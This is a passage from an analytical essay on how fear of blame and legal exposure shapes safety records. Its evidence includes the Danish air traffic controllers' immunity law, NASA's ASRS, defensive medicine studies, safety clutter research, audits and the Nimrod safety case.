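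The experiments with jurors show how readers respond to a frank analysis. They give a company reason to fear one, but they don't show whether its engineers know this or write differently because of it. A team also takes months to write a safety case. Its members have careers to protect and colleagues who will object, and lawyers may edit the result. Any of these conditions could strengthen or weaken an effect found in people working alone for an hour.

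Some evidence suggests that the change of setting matters. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) put staff from several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize what would be acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information, and its effects differed considerably from those in earlier laboratory work. Engineers may have stronger professional norms about evidence than advertisers do.

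An experiment on how engineers write hazard logs could reveal more than comparing signed logs with anonymous lists. Researchers could ask experienced engineers to write a hazard log for a pump with a planted keypad fault, and tell each engineer, at random, either that only the design team would read it or that a court could obtain it. The engineers would have no real employer to protect, so the result would probably understate the effect of a real threat.

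## What happens to records when legal exposure changes

Legislators sometimes change what a person stands to lose by writing something down, which creates a rough experiment. Aviation and medicine offer several examples, and researchers have also compared large numbers of drug labels and company reports.

### Denmark's air traffic controllers

A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft come closer together than the required minimum distance. Danish air traffic controllers used to leave many of these losses unreported because they feared punishment, especially if they were partly at fault, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). Its account comes from Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic service. In 2000 the chairman of the controllers' association described the problem on prime-time television, and Parliament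 changed the law the next year.

A controller who reports an incident within 72 hours is now immune from prosecution and discipline for it. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The public cannot obtain the report under freedom of information law, and anyone who breaks its confidentiality commits an offence. Naviair may still retrain controllers or take them off the job, but not as punishment.

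Parliament also made it an offence not to report. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller stays protected only if they report it too. Applied to the earlier worked example, the law reduced the blame for a recorded hazard and increased the blame for not reporting one.

In the best-known result, from the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of a new scheme, up from 15 the year before. But the new scheme covered many things besides losses of separation, including departures from procedure and radio or radar failures. Reports of losses of separation alone rose about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50.

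Denmark's 2003 conference paper *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* gives similar totals. The authorities received 3,617 reports from all of aviation in 2002, and about 24% of them, roughly 870, concerned air traffic. Reports of flight incidents rose by more than 75%. Pilots had already been filing these without protection from prosecution or the press, which may explain the smaller increase.

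Even the threefold rise can't be attributed to immunity alone. Reporting became compulsory at the same time as controllers gained immunity, and a fine for not reporting might have produced some of the increase by itself. Naviair also let controllers file from any computer and set up a department of investigators who told them the outcome of their reports. There was no comparison with controllers in a country whose law had stayed the same.

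### Why more reports need not mean more safety, or less

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. Suppose Danish controllers had 100 losses of separation in the year before the law and reported 15. If they reported 45 the next year, they might have had 60 losses and reported 75% of them, or 150 losses and reported 30%. The rise in reports therefore doesn't show whether flying became safer or more dangerous.

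To tell these cases apart, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as radar tracks. Without one, even regulators have to work out what a rise in reports means. When reported losses of separation in Swiss airspace increased in 2024, the regulator, FOCA, concluded that controllers at Zurich airport were reporting more of them.

### The American scheme

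The United States has an older scheme with narrower protection. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, because its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain, but that airline had told only its own pilots. As NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run a confidential reporting system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

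According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within 10 days will not be fined or suspended, though the FAA can still record the violation. This waiver doesn't apply to crimes, accidents or incompetence, or to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA cuts off the part of the form with the pilot's name, returns it to the pilot as proof of filing and eventually destroys the rest of the original.

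A pilot may file an ASRS report mainly to have that returned strip to show the FAA, which makes the report a defensive document. The FAA admits that some people may report to reduce their culpability, although it thinks this is becoming less common. But pilots can only get the protection by describing what happened, so even reports filed for selfish reasons give other pilots something to learn from. This is a counterexample to the idea that people who write to protect themselves must write less.

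NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and about 8,800 a month in 2023. The yearly total fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, and recovered to 106,087 by 2023. The FAA warns against using the figures to measure trends, because most reports are unverified and many incidents go unreported.

NASA says the number of accidents prevented cannot be known, but it can show that some reports lead to repairs. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots had trouble seeing in bad weather.

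A legal promise isn't always enough to make people report. American air traffic controllers could use ASRS, but between 2001 and 2011 they never sent it more than 1,689 reports in a year. Under a labour agreement, the FAA introduced a separate scheme for controllers, in which local committees review the reports and resolve the problems. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, found that controllers filed 8,474 reports through it in 2010, and that their share of the reports NASA received rose from about 1% to about 10%. ASRS officials also thought the reports had become more candid. The new scheme's different rules on confidentiality and punishment may explain part of the rise, but controllers may also have trusted the committees more or expected them to fix the problems they reported.

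Some evidence also suggests that reporting falls when legal exposure rises. The health care magazine PSQH, citing work by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, reports that when court proceedings threatened to expose people who had used confidential systems, reporting fell dramatically or stopped. This makes it harder to argue that the increases in reporting came only from publicity or better forms.

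### Fifteen thousand close encounters

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. The board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration could have used at any time, according to FlightGlobal.

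People can report a danger thousands of times without anyone removing it. In NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the board concluded that the FAA had neither analysed the data sufficiently nor acted in time. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, an NTSB official named Price told the board that the FAA had mostly reviewed the encounters one by one to see whether anyone had broken a rule. That kind of review can miss repeated encounters on the same stretch of river if none of them breaks a rule.

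Price also said that staff feared retaliation and that managers had often discouraged reports because the reports made the facility look bad. A law or an FAA policy can protect a controller who reports, but it doesn't remove a manager's incentive to keep the number of reports low.

The FAA also had warnings from its own inspections. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes checks that had found helicopters flying close to arriving airliners without either crew being told. In November 2024, two months before the collision, a team heard controllers tell airline crews that a helicopter had them in sight when its pilot hadn't yet said so. The NTSB thinks the FAA should have recognized these lapses as signs of a workforce under constant pressure to "make it work".

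### Doctors who can and cannot be sued

In medicine, legal exposure affects the care as well as the record of it. A doctor who orders a scan to guard against a lawsuit puts the patient through a procedure and adds a result to the file. Doctors call this defensive medicine. *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2005) reports that 93% of the doctors surveyed said they practised it. Of those who described their latest defensive act, 43% had ordered imaging that the patient didn't need.

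Chan points out in *Defensive Medicine Practices in Pennsylvania are Common* that the respondents were 824 Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, such as neurosurgery and obstetrics. They answered in 2003, when insurance against such lawsuits was expensive and hard to get. Many doctors wanted the law changed, which gave them a reason to emphasize the problem. The 93% also counts a doctor who orders one needless scan a year the same as a doctor who orders one every day.

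To measure how much care depends on the threat of a lawsuit, researchers need similar patients who differ in whether they can sue. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) notes that few settings allow this comparison. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found one in the US military. Active-duty soldiers can't sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital, but their families can, and everyone can sue over treatment in a civilian hospital.

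Soldiers are younger and fitter than many of their relatives, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Frakes and Gruber therefore also used the closure of military hospitals, which pushed patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. Soldiers who switched to civilian care gained the right to sue, which their families already had. If spending rose more for soldiers than for their families, the right to sue is a likely explanation, because both groups had changed hospitals.

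One study found that legal immunity reduced spending on hospital inpatients by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. In an interview about the study, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, the researchers said that much of the difference appeared to come from fewer diagnostic tests. They call their evidence "suggestive", but it comes from what doctors did rather than what doctors reported about themselves.

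The two results are compatible, because nearly every doctor can practise defensively some of the time while the total cost stays modest. But 5% may be too low for civilian medicine. When a soldier's family sues over care in a military hospital, the government is the defendant, so military doctors have less to fear from lawsuits than civilian doctors do. They also treat both patients who can sue and patients who can't, and may not change their habits from one to the next.

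The extra tests may protect doctors even if they do little for patients, which would give doctors a good reason to order them. Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine 'Work'?* describes research by Jena and colleagues, who found that doctors who spent more faced fewer malpractice claims in six of seven specialties. In internal medicine, the fifth of doctors who spent least, about $19,000 per hospital stay, had a 1.5% chance of an alleged malpractice incident in the following year, compared with 0.3% for the fifth who spent most, about $39,000. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but they couldn't tell whether the spending prevented injuries, discouraged lawsuits or was associated with some other quality of the doctors.

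### Admitting the error and offering money

Hospitals have traditionally told their staff to say little after an injury and let the lawyers handle it. In 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began investigating injuries and explaining to patients what happened. It apologizes and offers compensation if the care was at fault, and defends itself in court if the care was reasonable.

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared the years before and after the programme was fully in place. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical time to settle a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and monthly liability costs fell by more than half.

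The study had no comparison hospitals, and claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. One of the researchers ran the programme. The health system also employs its doctors and insures itself, which makes it easier to admit fault than in a hospital where each doctor has a separate insurer. Still, the figures are evidence against the lawyers' fear that candour would lead to many more lawsuits.

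Later studies are more mixed. *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with others that hadn't. The trend in new claims and in legal costs improved at some of the four, other outcomes didn't change significantly, and none of the hospitals did worse. This better-designed study found a smaller benefit, but it still supports the finding that hospitals can be honest without increasing their claims or legal costs.

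Unlike the previous two studies, *The "Seven Pillars" Response to Patient Safety Incidents* (Lambert, Centomani and colleagues, 2016) counted the reports staff filed. After the University of Illinois hospital in Chicago introduced its own version of the programme, incident reports nearly doubled while claims halved. The result comes from one hospital, so it isn't conclusive, and the programme included training that encouraged reports. But if candour mainly gave evidence to patients' lawyers, claims should have risen along with reports.

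The offer of money seems to matter. Most US states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence, in the hope that doctors would speak more freely and patients would sue less. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that these laws made no substantial difference to surgeons' chance of a claim, while doctors who didn't regularly operate became more likely to be sued. An apology may be a patient's first sign that something went wrong, and the patient can still find other evidence and sue. A doctor protected by such a law may therefore still have reason to say nothing.

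### Side effects on drug labels

Drug labels are the usual example of a document that fear of lawsuits has made too long. Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling*, used software to count the side effects on about 5,600 American labels. The average label listed 70 side effects, and the longest listed 525. Labels for commonly prescribed drugs averaged around 100.

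Duke blamed much of this on companies protecting themselves from lawsuits, but the count doesn't show that. Doctors have more chances to notice rare reactions to a widely used drug, and companies record every complaint in a clinical trial, including headaches that patients would also have had on a placebo. To isolate the effect of lawsuits, researchers would have to compare labels from companies with different legal exposure. Generic drug labels wouldn't help, because generic makers have to copy the original brand's label, even though they are much harder to sue over a missing warning.

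The harm from long lists is plausible but hard to measure, though research on alarms offers some evidence. Homendy cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of the collision alerts US controllers receive are a nuisance, and that such high rates may dull their response to the serious ones. A doctor looking for the dangerous reactions among 525 on a label may have a similar problem, but the label can at least put them in a box at the top.

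### Risk sections in company reports

Companies listed on US stock exchanges also publish long lists of risks. Since 2005, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required most of them to describe the main ones in their annual reports. Critics expected boilerplate that would fit any company.

Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, tested this by counting words associated with different types of risk. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it, and they gave more space to the type they were most exposed to. A company with heavy debts, for instance, would write more about finance. Investors also seemed to learn from the disclosures, because share prices and measures of how risky the shares were reflected their content, which should not have happened if the text had been generic.

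*Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) examines how the risk of lawsuits related to what companies wrote in their risk sections, both the voluntary ones from before 2005 and the later compulsory ones. In the voluntary period, companies at greater risk of being sued by shareholders disclosed more risks, changed the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. Their disclosures also gave investors more information about how risky the shares were.

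The companies at greater risk of being sued wrote more specific warnings and revised them more from year to year, which suggests that liability does not in itself produce empty text. The law's treatment of warnings probably explains this. Under a 1995 Act, a company whose forecast turns out wrong has a defence against its shareholders if it published "meaningful cautionary statements" alongside the forecast. Standard wording isn't supposed to qualify, so a company that feared a lawsuit had a reason to be specific.

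Companies at risk of lawsuits often have more volatile businesses and so more to warn about. This could explain why their sections are longer, but it less obviously explains why their sentences are clearer. A readable section can also omit the most important problem.

The courts may not reward specific wording as reliably as they are meant to under the Act. In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021) found that judges and the SEC were less likely to fault longer and more standard risk factor sections. If companies notice this, they will learn to pad these sections, as the banks that report too many customers learned to pad their reports.

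A company publishes the risk section of its annual report, and the warnings in it protect the company because investors could read them before they bought. An insulin pump's hazard log stays inside the company, so an entry about the keypad does not warn patients and may later prove that the company knew about the problem. The same fear of a lawsuit can therefore make a company write more in the annual report and less in the log.

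### Power's "small dent"

The military hospitals seem to support Power's prediction that changing liability law would reduce defensive habits only slightly. Soldiers have been unable to sue since a 1950 Supreme Court decision, so doctors have had decades to adjust, yet immunity reduced spending by only about 5%. But the figure also fits a simpler explanation than habit, that doctors order most tests because they think patients need them and lawsuits never had much influence.

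The Danish case is harder for Power to explain. Within a year of the new law, air traffic controllers who had kept quiet for years reported about three times as many losses of separation, as well as hundreds of other incidents. A settled professional habit of silence should have taken longer to break. Power could reply that he was writing about lawsuits and the wording of audit reports, while the Danish law dealt with prosecution and discipline and also made reporting compulsory.

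The reforms also differed in what they protected. The rule for soldiers protects the treatment but does not cover the record, while the Danish law protects a controller only if there is a report. Company reports show a similar pattern. After the SEC made risk sections compulsory, companies at low risk of being sued improved theirs until they were about as good as those of companies at higher risk. A reform that makes it harder to sue may well leave the paperwork much as it was, as Power expected, but people have quite quickly changed what they write when the law rewarded them for writing it.

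## Surveys, interviews and document studies inside organizations

Researchers who compare records from before and after a law changes learn little about why people wrote what they did. To find out, some researchers have asked managers and workers directly or read their files. Fear of blame comes up often in this research, usually alongside more ordinary causes of paperwork, such as a client's demands or an old form that nobody has withdrawn.

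### Decisions that managers admit were second best

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They defined a defensive decision as choosing the option that protects the manager over the one that is best for the organization, and asked managers how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Four in five managers reported at least one such decision, and 17% said that at least half of theirs were defensive.

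Managers passed the invitation down through six levels of the hierarchy, so only an estimated 1,500 to 2,700 of the roughly 20,000 managers received it. Artinger and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher than 2.5, because people tend to under-report such behaviour and managers who expected embarrassing answers may not have forwarded the invitation. But managers with a grievance may have been more eager to reply.

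The managers gave 298 usable examples, of which 35% were about avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, 19% about giving in to superiors and 13% about a lack of staff or other resources. One manager kept a senior colleague who was harming the team, because moving him would have meant a confrontation. Another gave a job to the weaker candidate under pressure from above. Neither mentioned a fear of blame. The figure of 2.5 therefore includes a good deal of ordinary conflict avoidance. Unlike most doctors in similar surveys, most of the managers did not see legal consequences as an important reason.

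Blame still seems to matter, because managers reported more defensive decisions when their teams responded to mistakes by looking for a culprit or made it unsafe to raise problems. The correlation was 0.31, so teams' attitudes to failure account for about a tenth of the variation between managers. Both measures came from the same questionnaire, so an unhappy manager may have given gloomy answers to both. The researchers say an experiment would be needed to establish the cause.

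Managers also named politics as a cause of defensive decisions, but those whose work local politicians directly influenced reported no more of these decisions than the rest. Artinger and colleagues suggest that politics may have been a scapegoat. Researchers who ask people why they behave defensively therefore have to allow for respondents shifting blame in their answers.

### Safety clutter

The German survey was about decisions in general. For safety documents, the researchers Drew Rae and David Provan offer a useful distinction. "Safety work" is what an organization does in the name of safety, such as holding inductions or filling in risk assessments. The "safety of work" is how well people are protected while they work. An organization can do more safety work without making anyone safer.

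*Smoke screen safety* lists the four kinds of safety work that Rae and Provan identify: affirming that safety matters, proving it to outsiders, setting rules, and changing the physical workplace. Defensive documentation belongs mainly to the second kind, but so does an honest report to a regulator, so the category doesn't show why a document was written. The article criticizes the scheme for leaving out helping people tackle risk, which its author considers the purpose of safety.

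In 2018, Rae, Provan and two colleagues gave the name "safety clutter" to procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out for safety but that do not make operational work safer. The notes to *What is safety clutter?*, a podcast episode about the paper, give three tests, which are roughly whether an activity contributes to safety (contribution), how confident people are that it does (confidence) and whether they agree about it (consensus). The last two are about opinion, so people may disagree about whether an activity is clutter or a safeguard.

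The paper describes three ways clutter builds up. Organizations duplicate activities, for instance by covering the same ladder on two forms. They generalize, applying a rule for one dangerous task to every task. They also over-specify, writing out steps that a competent worker doesn't need. All three happen because it is easier to add an activity than to remove one. According to myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, none of the organizations in the research required evidence before adding an activity.

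Fear of blame would help explain the imbalance. If a manager drops a form and someone is later hurt, the manager has to explain the decision, whereas nobody has to explain an unnecessary form. But organizations are also under constant pressure to make work safer, so a manager may add a form in the hope that it will help. The 2018 paper names and describes the problem but does not measure how much of it comes from each motive.

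Later work on construction identifies more causes of safety clutter. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that some practices survived out of habit long after conditions had changed. One safety coordinator described a generic policy that "does not match what we actually do now". Other practices rested on a mistaken belief, such as that a site's total injury rate is a reliable guide to its risk of serious injuries. After a serious accident, companies often imposed blanket rules on work where the danger didn't exist. RMIT's *New Findings from SHINe* traces clutter to every party in the industry and looks at what organizations require of one another. A contractor may produce a document it considers useless because a client insists on it.

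Even so, Lingard, in *What is safety clutter, really?*, reports that construction firms are reluctant to remove safety activities, despite concern about bloated systems.

The intensive care doctor Carl Horsley reports in HindSight (2017), an air traffic safety magazine, that his organization had 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines. Of these, 28% were out of date, and nearly 19% had been opened fewer than five times, even counting views by the people who wrote them. Horsley says staff often write such documents to satisfy outside agencies, because they believe a missing policy would expose the organization to criticism. With a policy in place, the organization can reply after an incident, "yes, we had a policy for that".

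These figures are good evidence that staff don't use many of the documents. The motive is Horsley's interpretation, and some unopened policies may cover rare emergencies.

Logan Water, an Australian utility, and the company Downer ran a trial to find out which safety paperwork they could cut. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* describes the second stage, which began in 2019 and covered five common controls. The trial found that cards telling workers to stop and think before a task were a waste of time and should go. It also found that permits, which authorize a particular dangerous job, were strongly associated with clutter but still "have their place".

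### Norwegian fish farms and cargo ships

In Norway, the state requires fish farms and coastal cargo ships to have safety management systems but lets each company decide most of the details. Many companies still ended up with far more rules than the state demanded. Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues investigated why in *How deregulation can become overregulation*, using interviews from 2017 with 35 employees of seven salmon farming companies and 10 ship's officers from six shipping companies.

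Some of the answers were about blame. A manager at a fish farm said the company needed a procedure for every task, because if something went wrong without one, "one gets hung". A ship's officer said many people called the whole system the "World Championship in liability disclaim". Størkersen and colleagues conclude that managers' fear of having too few procedures produces systems that hardly anyone reads or uses.

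Other answers concern money and certification. A cargo ship needs a safety certificate to operate, and profit margins are thin, so owners look for the cheapest system likely to pass an audit. They often buy a ready-made one from consultants who designed it for a larger vessel with more complex work. One officer's ship had to replace its simple sheets with 23 binders, though the crew later cut the system down. At the fish farms, insurers and private certification bodies required procedures beyond those in the state's rules. An owner might buy a system for these reasons without thinking about who would be blamed after an accident.

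Audits then added more paperwork. An auditor faulted one ship's crew for not planning each voyage, although every voyage was the same. Companies have to "close" such a finding, and writing a new procedure is an easy way to do so. Some paperwork came from a misunderstanding. One officer threw away many binders of safety meeting minutes that the company had kept only because of its own rule.

The article can't show which cause was most important. Størkersen and colleagues used only what people said about excessive rules and left out their good experiences, and they acknowledge that this skews the material. They also made no comparison with companies under detailed state rules, which might have produced just as much paperwork.

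Some people quoted in the article sound more favourable than its argument. A fish farm manager said the company's equipment rules were much stricter than the state's, and that this was best for the workers. Another thought frequent private audits made staff practise small things they would otherwise forget. The researchers found no evidence that anyone believed internal audits made the ships safer, but the officer they quote on this point said an auditor "saw everything we ourselves had become blind to".

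*Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, another Norwegian study, by Bjelle and Sydnes, found a similar mismatch. The companies managed safety largely through their workers' experience and wrote little of it down, while auditors concentrated on formal documents from higher up. This gives such companies a reason to write more, even if they have nothing to hide.

### Fantasy documents and permission to start

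The sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that have almost no practical use but reassure people that somebody has a danger under control. Clarke's examples included plans for huge oil spills and for accidents at nuclear plants. Responses to such disasters are hard to rehearse, so a plan can look convincing for years without anyone finding out whether it would work.

Interviewed by Kell in *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, the safety researcher Ben Hutchinson applies the idea to the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, where an explosion killed 29 people in 2010. The mine's ventilation plan appeared to follow the best international standards and listed sensible controls, but it could not work in practice. Hutchinson thinks a manager with such a plan might have worried less about gas.

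Kell, who used to run a construction company, describes a smaller case in which staff at one site proudly showed him their safety folders while a raised deck outside had no handrail along its edge.

People don't always write fantasy documents to protect themselves from blame. The staff with the folders seem to have been sincere, and they would probably have kept the same folders even if nobody could have blamed them. Probative blindness can also arise without any wish to avoid blame. But a plan its writers believe in can be more dangerous than one they know is only for show, because people who don't believe in the plan may still watch for the hazard.

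Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, suggest another reason for such plans. A contract may forbid work from starting until the contractor has written a safety plan. They call the plan an "enabling device" because completing it removes this obstacle. People may then believe they have also dealt with the danger, and start managing the document instead. The contractor's motive is to start the job, but it is easy to mistake for fear of blame because both produce a plan that nobody uses. The paper is theoretical and does not test how often this happens.

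### What audits find and what companies fix

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) studied why audits sometimes fail to expose plans that don't work. They examined 44 reports on major accidents for statements about what an audit could or should have done differently, and identified nine kinds of failure. Investigators write such statements with hindsight, and the reports include no audits that prevented an accident, so they can't show how often audits fail.

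The same three researchers avoided part of this problem in "Audit masquerade", a study of corrective actions, the changes that companies must make after an audit. They argue that these actions mostly improved the paperwork and seldom dealt with serious dangers, so the audits provided reassurance without fixing the underlying problems. For example, if an auditor finds an unsigned inspection form for a crane, the company can close the finding by getting the signature, even if the crane is unsafe.

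This evidence is closer to ordinary practice than a disaster report is, but it doesn't show that anyone was afraid. Auditors can check a signature in seconds, while judging a crane takes time and expertise. Companies may also have fixed the crane straight away, leaving only the form for the auditor to write up.

Hutchinson says in the interview with Kell that auditors described companies staging "a theatre for the day". The auditors sometimes had to accept that a company technically had what they were looking for, although they suspected something was wrong. This is better evidence of a wish to look good, because the auditors describe behaviour that changes when they arrive. But a company may be protecting a contract or certificate rather than avoiding blame for an accident.

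*Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011) argues that auditing of workplace safety has become a ritual. The failures it identifies include paperwork produced for the audit, a preoccupation with scores, and auditors who lack skill or independence. Better training might solve the last problem without changing who gets blamed.

Audits can also be stricter. The Office of the Federal Safety Commissioner, which accredits builders for Australian government projects, says in its *Fact Sheet* (2022) that it rarely closes a corrective action on paperwork alone and generally checks on site. The office is describing its own practice, but a builder who expects a site visit has less to gain from only rewriting a procedure.

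### What people value in written systems

Gelderen et al. (2017) found that hospital boards considered internal audits effective because they helped the boards identify safety problems and follow up improvements. During interviews and visits, auditors could pick up "soft signals" such as poor communication or an unsafe culture. One drawback the boards reported was that the written audit reports left these signals out. A board that read only the report would therefore have missed some of the most useful findings. The auditors may have omitted the signals because they feared the reaction or found an impression hard to prove.

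Boards may value an audit even if it does little for patients. Researchers who followed hospital wards for 15 months after internal audits found that patients' experiences and medication safety improved, but they found no effect on adverse outcomes. Serious harm may be too rare for a change to show up in that time.

HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, makes a much stronger claim for formal systems. Its *Culture follows structure* credits aviation, nuclear power and rail with "transformative reductions in harm" after safety management became a regulatory requirement. These industries also gained better technology and training over the same decades, so their safety records don't show how much the formal systems contributed. Much as Power does, HSSIB calls silence and self-protection among health staff a "rational adaptation" to their surroundings. But Power worries that formal controls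 encourage defensiveness, while HSSIB sees a well-designed system as part of the solution.

The evidence is especially thin for safety cases. Ibrahim Habli and colleagues have pointed out the lack of research testing whether safety cases work at all. Even the favourable review for HSE that Wilkinson cites falls well short of showing that they prevented accidents. Until someone measures how much a frank safety case reduces harm, nobody can say how much of that benefit is lost when one is written defensively. A regulator could start to find out by introducing safety cases at similar sites in different years and comparing leaks or equipment failures, which are common enough to count.

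### Whether the paperwork protects anyone

Defensive paperwork may also fail to protect its writers. The Australian lawyer Greg Smith argues in *Paper Safe* that surplus safety documents are a poor legal defence because a court compares them with what people did. Suppose a deckhand is hurt on one of the Norwegian ships with a system written for a larger vessel. The owner can produce a procedure for the task, but the crew will say they never followed it and that it didn't fit their ship. The document then shows that the owner had thought about the danger but hadn't made sure anyone acted on it. A one-page procedure that the crew used every day would be a better defence.

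Arinite's *Health and safety audits and inspections* warns that a problem a company has recorded and left open is worse than one it never recorded, because the company can no longer say that it didn't know. Arinite, which sells software for tracking audit findings, overstates how much ignorance protects a company. Not knowing about a risk didn't protect the National Coal Board in the Edwards case, although Pretty Polly's memorandum about noise did count against the firm. Arinite advises giving every finding an owner and a deadline, but a company that doubts it will meet the deadline then has a reason not to record the finding.

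The padded risk sections that Cazier and colleagues studied are counterevidence, since they did seem to protect companies. But those sections warn investors, and a court can assess much of a warning from its text. A safety procedure tells people what to do, so witnesses can testify about whether people followed it.

Lawyers also mostly see cases in which paperwork failed to keep the company out of trouble. If an inspector decides not to prosecute because of a thick file, the case never reaches a court. To test Smith's argument, researchers would have to compare what happened to companies with a lot of paperwork and companies with little after accidents of similar severity, including accidents that led to no charges.

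A document that fails to protect a company may still protect someone inside it. The Norwegian officer who described the liability championship said that managers ashore pushed responsibility onto the ship's crew. Officers received so many procedures that following them all was often nearly impossible, and anyone who broke one took the blame if something went wrong. A manager who writes such a procedure can say that the crew ignored it, which may be enough to save the manager's job even if it doesn't persuade a judge.

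## Inquiries and court files that show documents being shaped

Researchers who interview staff seldom see how a particular document changed, because few companies will hand over a draft, the final version and the emails in between. An inquiry after a disaster, or a court during a lawsuit, may get all three. The records of four cases contain real examples of the changes described earlier for the invented insulin pump. In some cases, people wrote that they wanted to avoid exposure, while in others a similar gap seems to have had a more ordinary cause.

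### The Nimrod safety case

RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. According to *MASSC*, the British military's manual on safety cases, it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. On that account, the valve that let out the fuel and the duct that ignited it were both working as designed. A good analysis of the design should have found the danger, even though an inspection for broken parts could have missed it.

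The RAF had paid for such an analysis. Three organizations produced the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005, according to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost at £400,000. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said that none of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had taken part, and that very few of them knew the safety case existed.

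Some of the safety case's statements were false, and anyone who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected most of them. It described the compartment where the fire started as having fire detection and suppression, but the compartment had neither. It described the hot duct as in use only while the engines started, although crews routinely used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning. It relied on insulation around the ducts, but the insulation had gaps and some ducting had none. *MASSC* also notes that the safety case put the chance of a fuel coupling leak at one per million flying hours. By 2006 there was about one such leak a fortnight.

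BAE also left much of the work unfinished. Its reports listed 40% of the hazards as "Open" and 30% as "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for more work. One of these was Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that the work was complete. Haddon-Cave said the customer signed it off "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The Review found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained unresolved.

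The customer and its adviser, QinetiQ, could have discovered the gap by reading the reports. The customer's project team had given the job to a fairly junior person and did not read them carefully. Hawkins relies on an independent reviewer to catch weak arguments. QinetiQ had that role for the Nimrod, but it sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting and then signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports.

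The fact that the entry for H73 was unfinished is weak evidence that unfinished entries caused the accident. Four hazards in ten were open, so any given hazard had a 40% chance of being among them, however dangerous it was. The project team later completed the paperwork by going through the outstanding hazards itself, but this made the aircraft no safer. The team rated H73 "Tolerable", which, according to the Review, it plainly was not.

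### Blame, belief or the contract

BAE's conduct at the handover makes more sense if it mainly wanted the customer to accept the work and the contract to end than if it was preparing for a future trial. The handover looks more like self-protection than any other part of the story, because BAE knew how much it had left undone and kept this from its customer. But BAE had written "Open" and "Unclassified" in its own reports, where the customer could have found them, and a company preparing for a trial would hardly have kept written proof that it hadn't finished.

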